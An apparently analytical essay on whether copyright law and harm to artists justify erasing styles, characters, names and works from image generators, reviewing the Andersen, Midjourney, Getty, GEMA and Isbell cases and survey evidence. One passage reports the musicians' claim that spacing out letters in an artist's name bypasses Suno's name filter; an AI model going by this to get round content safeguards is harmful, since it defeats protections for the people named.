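In its July 2024 report, the U.S. Copyright Office took artists' complaints about imitation seriously and said that appropriate remedies should be available. It quoted an anonymous artist who had searched Google in November 2023 for Kelly McKernan, a painter whose style researchers often erase, and found that the top result was an AI imitation. This person wrote that artists were competing with "a distorted version of themselves".

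The Office still recommended against a new federal right in style, for three main reasons besides the policy arguments for leaving style free. Such protection would conflict with section 102(b), the elements of a style are usually hard to define separately from a particular work, and other laws may already deal with unfair or deceptive imitation. The Office might reconsider if those laws turned out to be inadequate. It also left room for copyright claims where a request for an artist's style produces protected parts of a particular work, and where a developer used the artist's own works to train a system that imitates them.

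The U.S. Copyright Office cited *Douglas*, *Whitehead* and the 2023 order in *Tangle* for the rule that copyright does not protect style. These cases are a weak basis for a flat rule about pictures, because two of them concern writing and the Ninth Circuit reversed the *Tangle* order less than six months after the Office's report came out. The reversal does not establish a copyright in style, and other rulings support the Office, including one from 2025 over Meta's language model.

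### Routes outside copyright

The remedies the Office had in mind depend on deception or on a person's identity. The Lanham Act covers passing off and also false endorsement, which means suggesting that someone approves of a product when they don't. A seller who labels AI pictures "by Karla Ortiz" is a much more obvious target for such a claim than one who labels them as AI imitations.

Under the same Act, a few artists have tried to protect a style as trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognise a product's source. In 1992 a New York court temporarily stopped a company from selling pictures in the style of another company's "Women in Cafés" series, but Sobel notes that a court in Georgia disagreed in 1998. Tangle's trade dress claim failed even though its copyright claim survived.

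The Federal Trade Commission told the U.S. Copyright Office that imitating a creator's writing style may also be unfair competition or a deceptive practice. It mentioned imitation that deceives consumers, exploits a creator's reputation or reduces the value of the creator's works. That could in principle cover some honestly labelled imitations, but the Commission, not the artist, enforces the federal statute on such practices.

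Celebrities have won lawsuits over imitation under the right of publicity. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford had licensed a song and used another singer to imitate Bette Midler's version in a car commercial. Copyright law did not help Midler, because a voice is not a fixed work, but the Ninth Circuit allowed her claim under California law. The court wrote that "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity." Tom Waits won a similar case, *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), over a snack advertisement that imitated his singing. The same court also extended the idea to a robot that Samsung had dressed and posed like Vanna White, the host who turns the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*.

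Yi argues that a painter's style could count as part of the painter's identity in the same way. Courts have recognised a musician's performing style under Texas law and an athlete's style of play under California law, but a New York court has read that state's statute as not covering a style of performance.

A painter's claim under state law may also fail because federal copyright law overrides state rights that are equivalent to copyright. Midler and Waits avoided this problem because a voice belongs to a person and exists outside any recording, whereas a painter's style exists in paintings, which copyright covers. When a band sued over a video game that imitated its "distinctive sound", a court in Michigan held that copyright law overrode the claim, because the sound was that of a copyrighted song. A painter who relied on style alone could lose for a similar reason. The claim would be stronger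 if the developer or seller had also used the painter's name.

### Europe and Britain

EU and British law also protect expression but not ideas. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in two furniture disputes, *Mio* and *konektra*, that an infringing product must reproduce creative elements of the protected work in a recognisable way, and that a shared overall impression is not decisive. This seems less favourable to an artist claiming a style than the American tests, which give weight to how similar the works look as a whole.

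EU law has long allowed member states to adopt an exception for pastiche, roughly the open imitation of another work's style, and Britain introduced its own in 2014 for uses that count as fair dealing. An artist who borrows only a style doesn't infringe copyright, so the exception matters when the imitation also takes protected expression. Even then, it doesn't always apply. In 2022 an English court considered a dinner show that used characters from the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*. The judge held that copyright protected the character Del Boy and rejected the pastiche defence because the show had borrowed the characters, their histories and their catchphrases wholesale.

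### Four different targets

A developer who follows copyright law therefore has to decide whether what they want to erase is a work, a character, a name or a style. The books of Theodor Geisel, who wrote and drew as Dr. Seuss, contain all four.

A page of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* is a work that copyright clearly covers, and the closest match is an edit aimed at that one picture, like the one Gandikota and colleagues tested on *The Starry Night*. The Grinch is a character, so an edit has to work whether the user asks for a cartoon, a clay model or a photograph, but it should not affect other bad-tempered furry creatures. Copyright does not protect the name "Dr. Seuss", though trade mark law may, and a prompt-specific edit such as ESD-x can weaken the model's response to it.

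The bendy buildings and looping lines of Theodor Geisel (Dr. Seuss) are a style. The legal case for erasure is weakest for a style, and the global edit needed to remove one would do the most damage. Still, in 2020 Geisel's company defeated a fair use defence of a book that sent the crew of *Star Trek* through Seuss-like landscapes. Buccafusco criticises the court for defining the style from several of Geisel's books, but the landscapes also resembled those in one specific book, *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

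Most erasure methods start from a word or phrase, which may not separate a character from a book or a style. A developer who enters "Dr. Seuss" is likely to weaken the Grinch, the books and the style together, because the model associates all of them with the name. If the legal complaint is only about the Grinch, the developer should enter "the Grinch" and then check that the model can still draw a crooked house on a hill in Seuss's style.

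## What the lawsuits over image generators have decided

The lawsuits over image generators have so far given developers little guidance on what to erase. In the three American cases discussed here, no judge has yet ruled on whether a company may train an image generator on copyrighted pictures without permission, or on whether any particular output infringes. Courts in London and Munich have ruled on whether a trained model can contain copies of the works it learned from, but they disagree.

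The plaintiffs object to four acts: copying works to train a model, distributing a model that contains copies, generating infringing outputs, and using artists' names. Many object to more than one. The table shows where the cases stood in autumn 2026. It includes the cases against OpenAI and Suno, which concern song lyrics and music, because they raise questions that also apply to images.

| Case | Acts complained of | What a court has decided |
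|---|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* (California) | Training, the model as a copy, outputs, names | Most claims are plausible enough to go ahead |
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney (California) | Training, outputs | Only disputes about evidence |
| EVOX v. Stability AI (California) | Training, outputs | Nothing yet |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (London) | The model as a copy, watermarks in outputs | The model is not a copy, but some watermarks infringed trade marks |
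| GEMA v. OpenAI and GEMA v. Suno (Munich) | The model as a copy, outputs | The models contain copies, and the outputs infringe |
| Isbell v. Suno (Boston) | Names and identity | Nothing yet |

### The artists' case against four companies

In January 2023 Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. Seven more artists, including Greg Rutkowski, later joined them, and they added a fourth defendant, Runway, which they say helped train Stable Diffusion. Researchers have used both McKernan's and Rutkowski's styles as targets for erasure, so this is the obvious case in which to check whether copyright gives a reason to erase living artists' styles.

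In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original complaint, leaving only the claim that Stability AI had copied the artists' pictures for training. According to *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit* (2023), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Midjourney's lawyers, the artists had alleged little more against Midjourney and DeviantArt than that the companies used Stable Diffusion. The artists had also argued that the model's outputs infringed because they derived from the training pictures. Orrick required them to show that an output was substantially similar to one of those pictures, as the law firm Finnegan explains. Under that ruling, a new picture in McKernan's style does not infringe merely because the model trained on McKernan's work.

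The artists did much better with their second attempt. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let all the copyright claims proceed against all four companies. He did not decide whether anyone had infringed, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a plausible claim.

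The simplest claim is about training. The artists point out that the LAION collection contains only the web addresses of pictures, so anyone who trains on it must first download copies. Midjourney objected that the artists had not named the specific works it used. Orrick ruled that they did not need to do so yet, given the size of the collection.

The artists also claim that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy of their work. They rely partly on a remark by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. That can't be literally true, because a one-megabyte picture would shrink to about 20 bytes, far too few to recreate it. Their better evidence is research by Nicholas Carlini, who got version 1.4 to produce near-copies of some training pictures. DeviantArt answered that he had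 found only 109 near-copies after studying 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures. Orrick refused to settle this without evidence, but he did not think the claim would fail just because a model might hold works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations".

Carlini's figures suggest that the model memorised a small number of works, mostly ones that appeared many times in its training data. A developer could reasonably erase those one by one. It is much less clear whether they include the artists' own pictures. Orrick permanently dismissed the artists' claims that the companies had removed copyright notices, because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works.

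The claims about names concern only Midjourney. Its chief executive, David Holz, posted a list of 4,700 artists on the chat platform Discord and promoted it as a guide to the styles the product could produce. Five of the plaintiffs were on the list, including Ortiz and Rutkowski. They say that the list, and a public showcase of pictures made with their names, falsely implied that they endorsed Midjourney. Orrick left the question of whether a sensible customer would be misled to a later stage. The showcase may be the stronger evidence, because few people would suppose that 4,700 artists had all endorsed one product.

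Erasing the names from the model would not directly address this claim, because the false impression comes from the advertising. Midjourney could take down the list and the showcase without changing the model.

The same five artists bring a trade dress claim, which depends more on the model. They argue that CLIP, the component that connects words with pictures, works as a "trade dress database" that reproduces each artist's look when a user types the artist's name. A prompt-specific edit would weaken the connection between name and look, as the new text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.0 apparently did for Rutkowski. Orrick acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have "almost uniformly" refused to protect an artist's style as a trade mark, but he wanted a full record before ruling.

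The next major hearing is now set for 29 September 2027, according to *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) on PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. Orrick will then consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a wider class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has set no trial date, but he wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays. The copyright claims against all four companies remain, as do the claims against Midjourney over endorsement and trade dress.

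### Characters, and who draws them

The film studios have a much easier target to define, because copyright can cover a character and they do not need to own a style. Grant (2026) reports in *Midjourney strikes back* that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in 2025 over characters such as Yoda, Bart Simpson and Superman. The studios object to Midjourney training on pictures of these characters and letting users generate new ones.

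Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It also accuses the studios of using AI in the same way, which it says would be strong evidence that the industry considers the practice fair. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Midjourney has asked for a review of that order.

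A more important dispute is about who makes an infringing picture when a customer types "Yoda". Midjourney infringes directly if it makes the picture, but if the customer does, the studios have to show that Midjourney is responsible for the customer's infringement, which is known as secondary liability. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited secondary liability for internet providers in a case involving Cox. Midjourney cites that ruling against one of the studios' claims, contributory infringement. The studios reply that the ruling still lets them sue a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. As of mid-October, the judge had not ruled on this question.

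If liability for customers' pictures depends on intent, it will be hard to accuse a company that has erased Yoda of promoting pictures of him. But a company that never encouraged such pictures might face little risk of this liability even if it doesn't erase him. A win for Midjourney on this point would therefore weaken one legal reason for erasing characters, although the studios' claims of direct infringement would remain.

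The studios will soon be able to examine Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September, agreed by both sides. Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. It must include the captions, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing.

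The captions should let the experts count the training pictures labeled as Yoda and perhaps find out where they came from. A developer would need the same information to remove those pictures. But the order is a step in gathering evidence and does not require Midjourney to remove anything.

Erasure would address the studios' complaint about future outputs better than most of the other claims in these cases, because a character has a name, an owner and fairly clear limits. The edit would have to work for descriptions too, or a user could still request Yoda as "a small, green, long-eared sage with a walking stick". Midjourney runs its own service, so it could also check finished pictures. Neither measure would deal with pictures that customers have already made or with the copies made for training.

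### Photographs with the same look

EVOX Productions photographs cars for commercial use. In July 2026 it sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, alleging that the LAION collections contained about 104,000 of its pictures. On 12 October, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the case, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

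Stability AI argues that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. If that is a fair description, the claim over outputs is weak, because photographers must be free to photograph cars against white backgrounds. EVOX's claim would be stronger if it could show an output that copied the particular choices in one of its photographs. Stability AI also argues that users, not the company, generate the pictures. The court has not ruled on any of these arguments, and a hearing is set for 11 January 2027.

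EVOX's case would be hard to handle by erasure. Few people type "EVOX" when they want a car picture, so editing the name would achieve little. A global edit to suppress evenly lit cars on white backgrounds would damage catalogue pictures in general, most of which have nothing to do with EVOX.

The companies defend against the training claim by arguing fair use and also that EVOX sued too late, because Stable Diffusion and the LAION collections were public by October 2022, more than three years before the complaint. If the judge agrees that the suit was late, EVOX could lose the training claim without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

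### Does a model contain copies?

What a model still holds after suppression matters legally if the model itself can be an infringing copy.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty had dropped its claims over outputs by the end of the trial. It had also dropped its claims over training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It was left arguing that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

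Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and were the product of patterns learned in training (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). The developers had copied Getty's pictures in the process of making the model, but this did not change her conclusion.

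Getty did win a small part of its case. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark, and the judge found that this infringed Getty's trade marks in limited circumstances. She held Stability AI responsible, not the user, because the company controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

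A watermark is a very good erasure target. Hardly anyone wants one in a picture, so a global edit would take almost nothing away from users, and it would address the trade mark complaint about future outputs. It would not help photographers who object to the training, and it might even weaken their position, because the watermark was visible evidence that the model had learned from Getty's pictures.

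A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached a very different conclusion about copies in models. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known authors. GEMA argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple requests (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The court held that OpenAI reproduced the lyrics both by memorising them in the model and by delivering them to users (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception covered preparing the training data, but held that it did not cover memorising the lyrics in the model.

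The same court went into more detail on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, GEMA gave the system the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", without specifying any melody. It entered identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song, and some of the results were recognisably like the originals. The court thought the similarities were too long and complex to be chance, and concluded that Suno's models contained the songs and that Suno was responsible for the outputs. It held that a model can contain a work without storing it as a separate file, as long as the model's parameters fix the work in a form that someone can make perceptible by technical means.

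The court's inference that the model stored copies seems reasonable for the songs it reproduced in detail, because repeating a prompt cannot add a melody that wasn't in it. Suno can still fairly object that a result which appears once in 176 attempts looks less like a stored copy than one that appears every time.

The London and Munich rulings may conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed the Munich court near-copies of particular works, while Getty had dropped its claims over outputs by the end of the London trial. A model could memorise a famous chorus but retain nothing recognisable of an ordinary stock photograph. The courts do differ over what counts as a copy. Smith's statement that the weights never contained a copy is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Gandikota and colleagues that Stable Diffusion had memorised *The Starry Night*. A model could memorise a painting still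 in copyright in the same way.

None of these rulings is final. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and Tobitt (2025) quotes her view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Suno can still challenge the ruling against it. The EU's Court of Justice may also give guidance on memorisation in a pending case, *Like Company*.

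If higher courts follow the Munich court, developers will have to care about what remains in a model after an edit. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. An output filter could stop the reproduction but not the storage. An edit to the weights might stop both, but only if the lyrics could no longer be recovered. If someone could recover a protected picture with a specially calculated input, as Gong and colleagues recovered nudes, the Munich test suggests that the model still contained a copy.

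The court recognised that removing training data from a finished model is difficult, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests combining filters with licences or retraining for future versions. If higher courts follow the London ruling instead, training on an unlicensed picture would not make the model itself unlawful, and suppressing infringing outputs would be enough from then on.

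### Musicians who sue over their names

On 31 August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno in Boston under the right of publicity in several states and an Illinois law about biometric data. They made no copyright claim. They say the right of publicity stays with the performer even after a record label has bought the recordings. That argument would help an illustrator like Hollie Mengert, whose clients own many of her pictures.

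In their *Class Action Complaint*, the musicians describe typing only a performer's name into Suno. "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues song with a male singer, and "Less Than Jake", the name of a ska-punk band, produced ska-punk. Suno says it does not use artists' names as a category of training data and that it blocks them in prompts. The musicians reply that putting a space between the letters, as in "t o m w a i t s", bypasses the filter.

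These examples are good evidence that Suno's model connects names with kinds of music, but weaker evidence that it holds a person's identity, since thousands of people sing blues. The musicians' account of Buddy Guy supports their claim better, because they say the singing itself resembled his voice. No court has tested any of this, and FindLaw calls the legal theory ambitious. A court would have to accept that a model can use a musician's identity commercially without a photograph or a direct clone of the voice.

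The musicians also object to a Suno practice that closely resembles erasure. When a user types "taylor swift" without the space, Suno replaces the name with labels such as "Pop" and "Country", much as ErasePro replaces a painter's name with "artist". The musicians argue that this replacement proves Suno recognised the name. They say even a good filter is "only an end-layer constraint on visible outputs" and does not undo the earlier extraction of their identities. They want the court to stop Suno from capturing and storing those identities, as well as exploiting them.

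A prompt-specific edit would therefore address only part of the complaint. It would help from then on if a court found that Suno was wrong to respond to names, but if the court found that Suno was wrong to take the identity during training, Suno would need to remove it or get permission. Copyright law may also override painters' state-law claims, which is why Orrick dismissed the artists' claims for unjust enrichment. The artists told him the claims were about their "artistic personas", but they had based them on the use of their works.

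### Why a later edit does not undo the copying

If Stability AI had no right to download Ortiz's paintings for training, changing the model years later would not give it that right or remove any liability for the copies it had already made. Erasure changes the model's weights but not the downloaded pictures, which are separate files.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about books, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Anthropic's language model on them was fair use, but he did not excuse the pirated copies that the company kept in a permanent library. Dunning and Bepko (2026), in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, note that these allegedly included books the company had decided not to use for training. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. If a company can face trial over copies that never influenced a model, editing the model can't remove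 all of its legal risk.

An edit might still help indirectly, through fair use. Alsup, and Judge Vincent Chhabria in a case against Meta, both found training on books fair where the models did not substantially reproduce them. Dunning and Bepko, whose firm represents Midjourney, add that the Copyright Office thinks effective safeguards on outputs can count in a developer's favour. In the Suno case, the Munich court considered American fair use and rejected it, largely because the system could produce songs so similar to the originals. A developer who prevents such outputs before releasing a model therefore seems to have a better defence of the training itself. An edit made after a lawsuit begins will probably count for less, because people have already used the earlier version.

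American law on this is still unsettled. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI's training on books and news articles was fair use. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that Midjourney and Runway asked in late October 2026 to file briefs supporting OpenAI. A ruling for OpenAI would not bind Judge Orrick in California, but it would give image companies another decision to cite. If the courts find that training was fair use, there will be no unlawful copying for an edit to the model to undo, but the disputes over outputs and names will remain.

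If courts find that the copying was unlawful, retraining without Ortiz's paintings would stop the new model from benefiting from them, but she could still seek compensation for the earlier copies. When a company gives its model away, releasing an edited version also doesn't change the copies people already have. People have had Stable Diffusion on their own computers since 2022.

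## Whether imitating a style injures the artist

Even if the courts decide that anyone may generate pictures in Kelly McKernan's style, a developer would still have a reason, on the harm view, to erase the style if those pictures hurt McKernan. Whether the pictures hurt McKernan is largely a question of fact.

Artists describe four injuries. Clients who would have hired them use a generator instead. Generated pictures flood the market, so buyers pay less or never find the artist's work. People pass off generated pictures as the artist's own. And so many imitations can appear online under an artist's name that the artist no longer controls what the public sees there. These injuries don't always occur together. Hollie Mengert, for example, objected to the use of her name but did not claim to have lost work.

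### How many styles can a model imitate?

A model can injure an artist by imitating their style only if it is able to imitate it. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, measured how often three models could do so. Earlier researchers had looked for generated pictures that nearly duplicated a training picture, a method that misses imitation of style. A style consists of features that recur across many works, and a new picture can have those features without copying any one of them.

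The researchers therefore treated the problem as one of sorting sets of pictures by artist. If a program can identify an artist from a set of their real paintings, the artist has a distinctive style. If it attributes a set of generated pictures to the same artist, the model has probably copied that style.

Their tool, ArtSavant, uses about 91,000 paintings from the website WikiArt by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works. It has two parts:

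- *DeepMatch* is a small neural network that assigns each picture to an artist. It names an artist for the whole set only if at least half the pictures go to that artist. On real paintings kept out of its training, it was right about 73% of single pictures and 89% of artists.
- *TagMatch* labels each picture with terms from a list of 260, such as "simple colors", and looks for combinations that few other artists share. Its first choice was right for only 62% of artists, but a judge or jury can see which features led to the match.

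The researchers then prompted three models with the title of a real painting and the artist's name, such as "the starry night by Vincent Van Gogh". The models were Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney pictures. On average, DeepMatch recognised 20.2% of the 372 artists, and TagMatch recognised 13%. For about half the artists, DeepMatch assigned less than a fifth of the generated pictures to the right person. But for 16 artists it got at least three-quarters right. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, and two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

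Moayeri and colleagues describe the 20% as artists at high risk of style copying. The figure could be too low, because a network trained on real paintings may miss an imitation that would satisfy a client. It could also be too high, because the prompts named real paintings, so the network may have recognised subjects as well as styles. One combination of labels that identified the Dutch painter Salomon van Ruysdael included "boats". Artists with 100 works on WikiArt are better known than most working illustrators, whose names probably have less effect on a model. ArtSavant's test did not cover models fine-tuned on a single illustrator's pictures, as in Mengert's case.

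Both versions of Stable Diffusion are also old, dating from 2022. Artists' names lost much of their effect in version 2.0, which may have lowered the average. Today's generators follow prompts much more closely and can probably imitate more artists, except where a company blocks the names. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to the current risk.

### Lost commissions

Two British professional bodies have surveyed their members and colleagues about lost work. The Association of Illustrators published its survey in autumn 2026, and the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reports the main results in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). The Association of Photographers published its own in January, as reported in PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) and Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*.

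| | Illustrators | Photographers |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered in 2026 | 549 | About 600 of 3,000 members |
| Had lost work to AI, 2025 survey | 32% | 58% |
| Had lost work to AI, 2026 survey | 46% | 58% |
| Income over the past year | Fell for more than half, and by over 50% for 22% | Rose 10% |
| Size of the losses | £10,000 or more for nearly a quarter of those who could estimate them | About £34,900 on average, up from £14,400 |

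The photographers' figures don't necessarily conflict, since a person can lose some jobs to AI and still earn more than the year before. Photographers who have left the profession are also unlikely to answer a members' survey, which would make the average income look higher than it is.

Other biases run the opposite way. People who have lost work have more reason to reply. The Association of Illustrators opened the invitation to its survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, by mentioning reduced fees and style imitation, and told illustrators it wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening. The rise from 32% to 46% may also overstate the change, because anyone who has ever lost a job to AI can keep reporting it every year. The association's report warns against blaming AI for everything, since illustrators also face a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

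Some of the answers are less open to these doubts, because illustrators know what a client has sent them, even though they often have to guess why a client stopped calling. According to 新京报, 62% of respondents had received AI pictures in a client's brief or visual references, 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one, and 31% had been pressured to accept lower fees. Corrêa de Brito (2026) adds in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comics artists had lost jobs to AI and had also been hired to refine its pictures.

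American data on the wider arts show much less damage. The economist Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, describes a study that combined Gallup's workforce surveys with federal labour statistics and found little evidence so far that generative AI had broadly reduced artists' earnings. A summary of the research, *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, reports that exposure to AI was associated with changes in hours more than in pay. Artists might be producing more versions of each piece for the same money, or effects on pay might take longer to appear. These findings are compatible with the British ones, because an average across many artistic occupations could easily hide a bad year for freelance illustrators.

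Many illustrators have probably lost work to image generators, but these surveys don't show how much of that loss is due to imitation, because they count commissions lost to AI of any kind. An illustrator loses the same fee whether a publisher generates a cover in no particular style or types the illustrator's name into the prompt. Erasing the name would prevent only the second kind of loss, and only if the publisher wouldn't accept a different style instead of paying for a commission. To justify erasing a style, a developer would want evidence that clients use the model to get a particular artist's look for less. Ortiz's evidence that people used Rutkowski's name in prompts hundreds of thousands of times shows demand for his look, but most of those people may never have intended to hire a painter.

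### Crowded out on Pixiv

A large volume of generated images can hurt artists even if no client turns them down. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, looked for this effect on Pixiv, a large platform for anime- and manga-style art. They studied artists who were already posting when a prominent image generator came out and who did not adopt AI as their main tool. After the launch, illustrators uploaded significantly fewer pictures, and viewers bookmarked their work less. Comic artists reduced their uploads less, which the researchers attribute to the need for a consistent style across panels.

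This design is stronger than a survey because it records what people did and compares artists who faced different amounts of competition. Illustrators who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as those from Pokémon, reduced their uploads more than other illustrators did. Some avoided tags popular with AI users or began to draw a wider range of characters. But uploads and bookmarks don't measure income, and the effect on comics may have grown as generators have become more consistent.

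The Pixiv result suggests that the illustrators suffered most where AI competed with them over popular characters. Erasing Pokémon from the model, although the illustrators don't own it, would probably have helped them more than erasing their names.

### Market dilution

In American law, the debate about a flooded market is part of fair use, where judges weigh four factors, including the effect of the copying on the market for the original. The usual concern is that people will buy a copy instead of the original. Market dilution is the theory that a large number of new works can also damage that market, even if none of them infringes. For example, if a model trained on an illustrator's fox pictures lets people sell ten thousand new ones, the illustrator may sell fewer prints even if none of the new pictures copies an existing one.

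The Copyright Office endorsed the theory in 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on AI training. According to Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training expose judicial split*, the Office holds that courts should consider how AI might erode the incentive to create, even if the harm has not fully arrived. The law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* objects that the theory is new and untested, and that under it new works count as harmful simply because they belong to the same genre as old ones.

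Two federal judges in California split on market dilution within days of each other in June 2025 (Troutman, 2025). In the case against Anthropic, Judge Alsup rejected the theory, comparing the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Judge Chhabria thought this was a bad comparison because teaching schoolchildren doesn't let a single person produce countless competing works with hardly any effort. He still ruled for Meta, but according to Winters and Mechling (2025), the authors could have avoided that result with any "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all."

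Evidence about one painter would be hard to produce, because the painter would have to show what their sales would have been without the generator and that the loss came from a model trained on their paintings, not from AI in general. The Pixiv study is closer than the surveys to the evidence Chhabria wanted, but it describes a whole platform.

No appeals court has settled whether imitating a style injures the artist. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia issued what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. A start-up called Ross had used material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train an AI search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use, partly because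 Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose. An image generator competes much less directly with each of the millions of artists in its training data, so the ruling helps them only a little. The day after the ruling, Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory about competition from AI works as unsettled.

Judge Stein may be the next to decide, in the New York cases against OpenAI. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. Publishers warned Stein of lost revenue from a flood of AI books. Unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre novelists would worry more about losing their place on Amazon as the company's models improved.

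### Is losing to a competitor an injury?

Many of the other briefs accept that authors may lose money but deny that copyright should do anything about it. The Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition". EFF gives the example of a reader who buys AI-assisted romances instead of the *Bridgerton* novels. As long as the new books don't infringe, the *Bridgerton* author has no right to keep them off the market. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion—Part 1: Competition Is Not Infringement* (2026), a December essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, states the same view in its title. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that rights held by individuals are a poor fit for speculative harm to authors as a group, though it accepts that some indirect kinds of substitution might count.

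The argument is much older than AI. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's losses. He thought the losers had no legal or moral right to be protected from those losses unless the winner had used fraud, treachery or force.

Lost income sets back an artist's interests, so it counts as harm. But a cheaper human illustrator who paints in a similar style causes the same kind of loss, and hardly anyone would stop them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to erase styles on grounds of harm. They also have to count the gains, such as a small charity getting a poster it could never have commissioned.

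Artists can answer that the company built this competitor from their own paintings, but that is an objection to training, which a later edit does not undo. Their argument from scale fits the harm view better, because a loss that society tolerates for a few people may be unacceptable when it ends a profession. But erasing individual styles does little to address scale, since large numbers of generated fantasy paintings would compete with Rutkowski's whether or not the model responded to his name.

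### Names and reputations

The reply about competition does not apply to false attribution, because Mill makes an exception for fraud. A buyer who pays for a painting "by Kelly McKernan" and gets a generated one has been cheated, and McKernan has lost a sale and perhaps some reputation. The Authors Guild told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2024 that false attribution of AI works had recently risen sharply, and it wants a ban on using authors' names on such works without permission. Editing a model can make the fake harder to produce, but it cannot stop anyone from putting McKernan's name on a picture made another way.

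Losing control of a public identity is different, because it can happen even when nobody lies. The Google search for McKernan, for example, put an AI imitation at the top of the results. Even if everyone who posted such pictures labelled them as AI, a gallery owner who searched for the painter would still have seen somebody else's picture first. The anonymous artist who reported the search told the Copyright Office that this had a "chilling effect on artists' agency" and on their ability to control their identity online. This was one search on one day, and search results change, but Rutkowski complained of the same thing.

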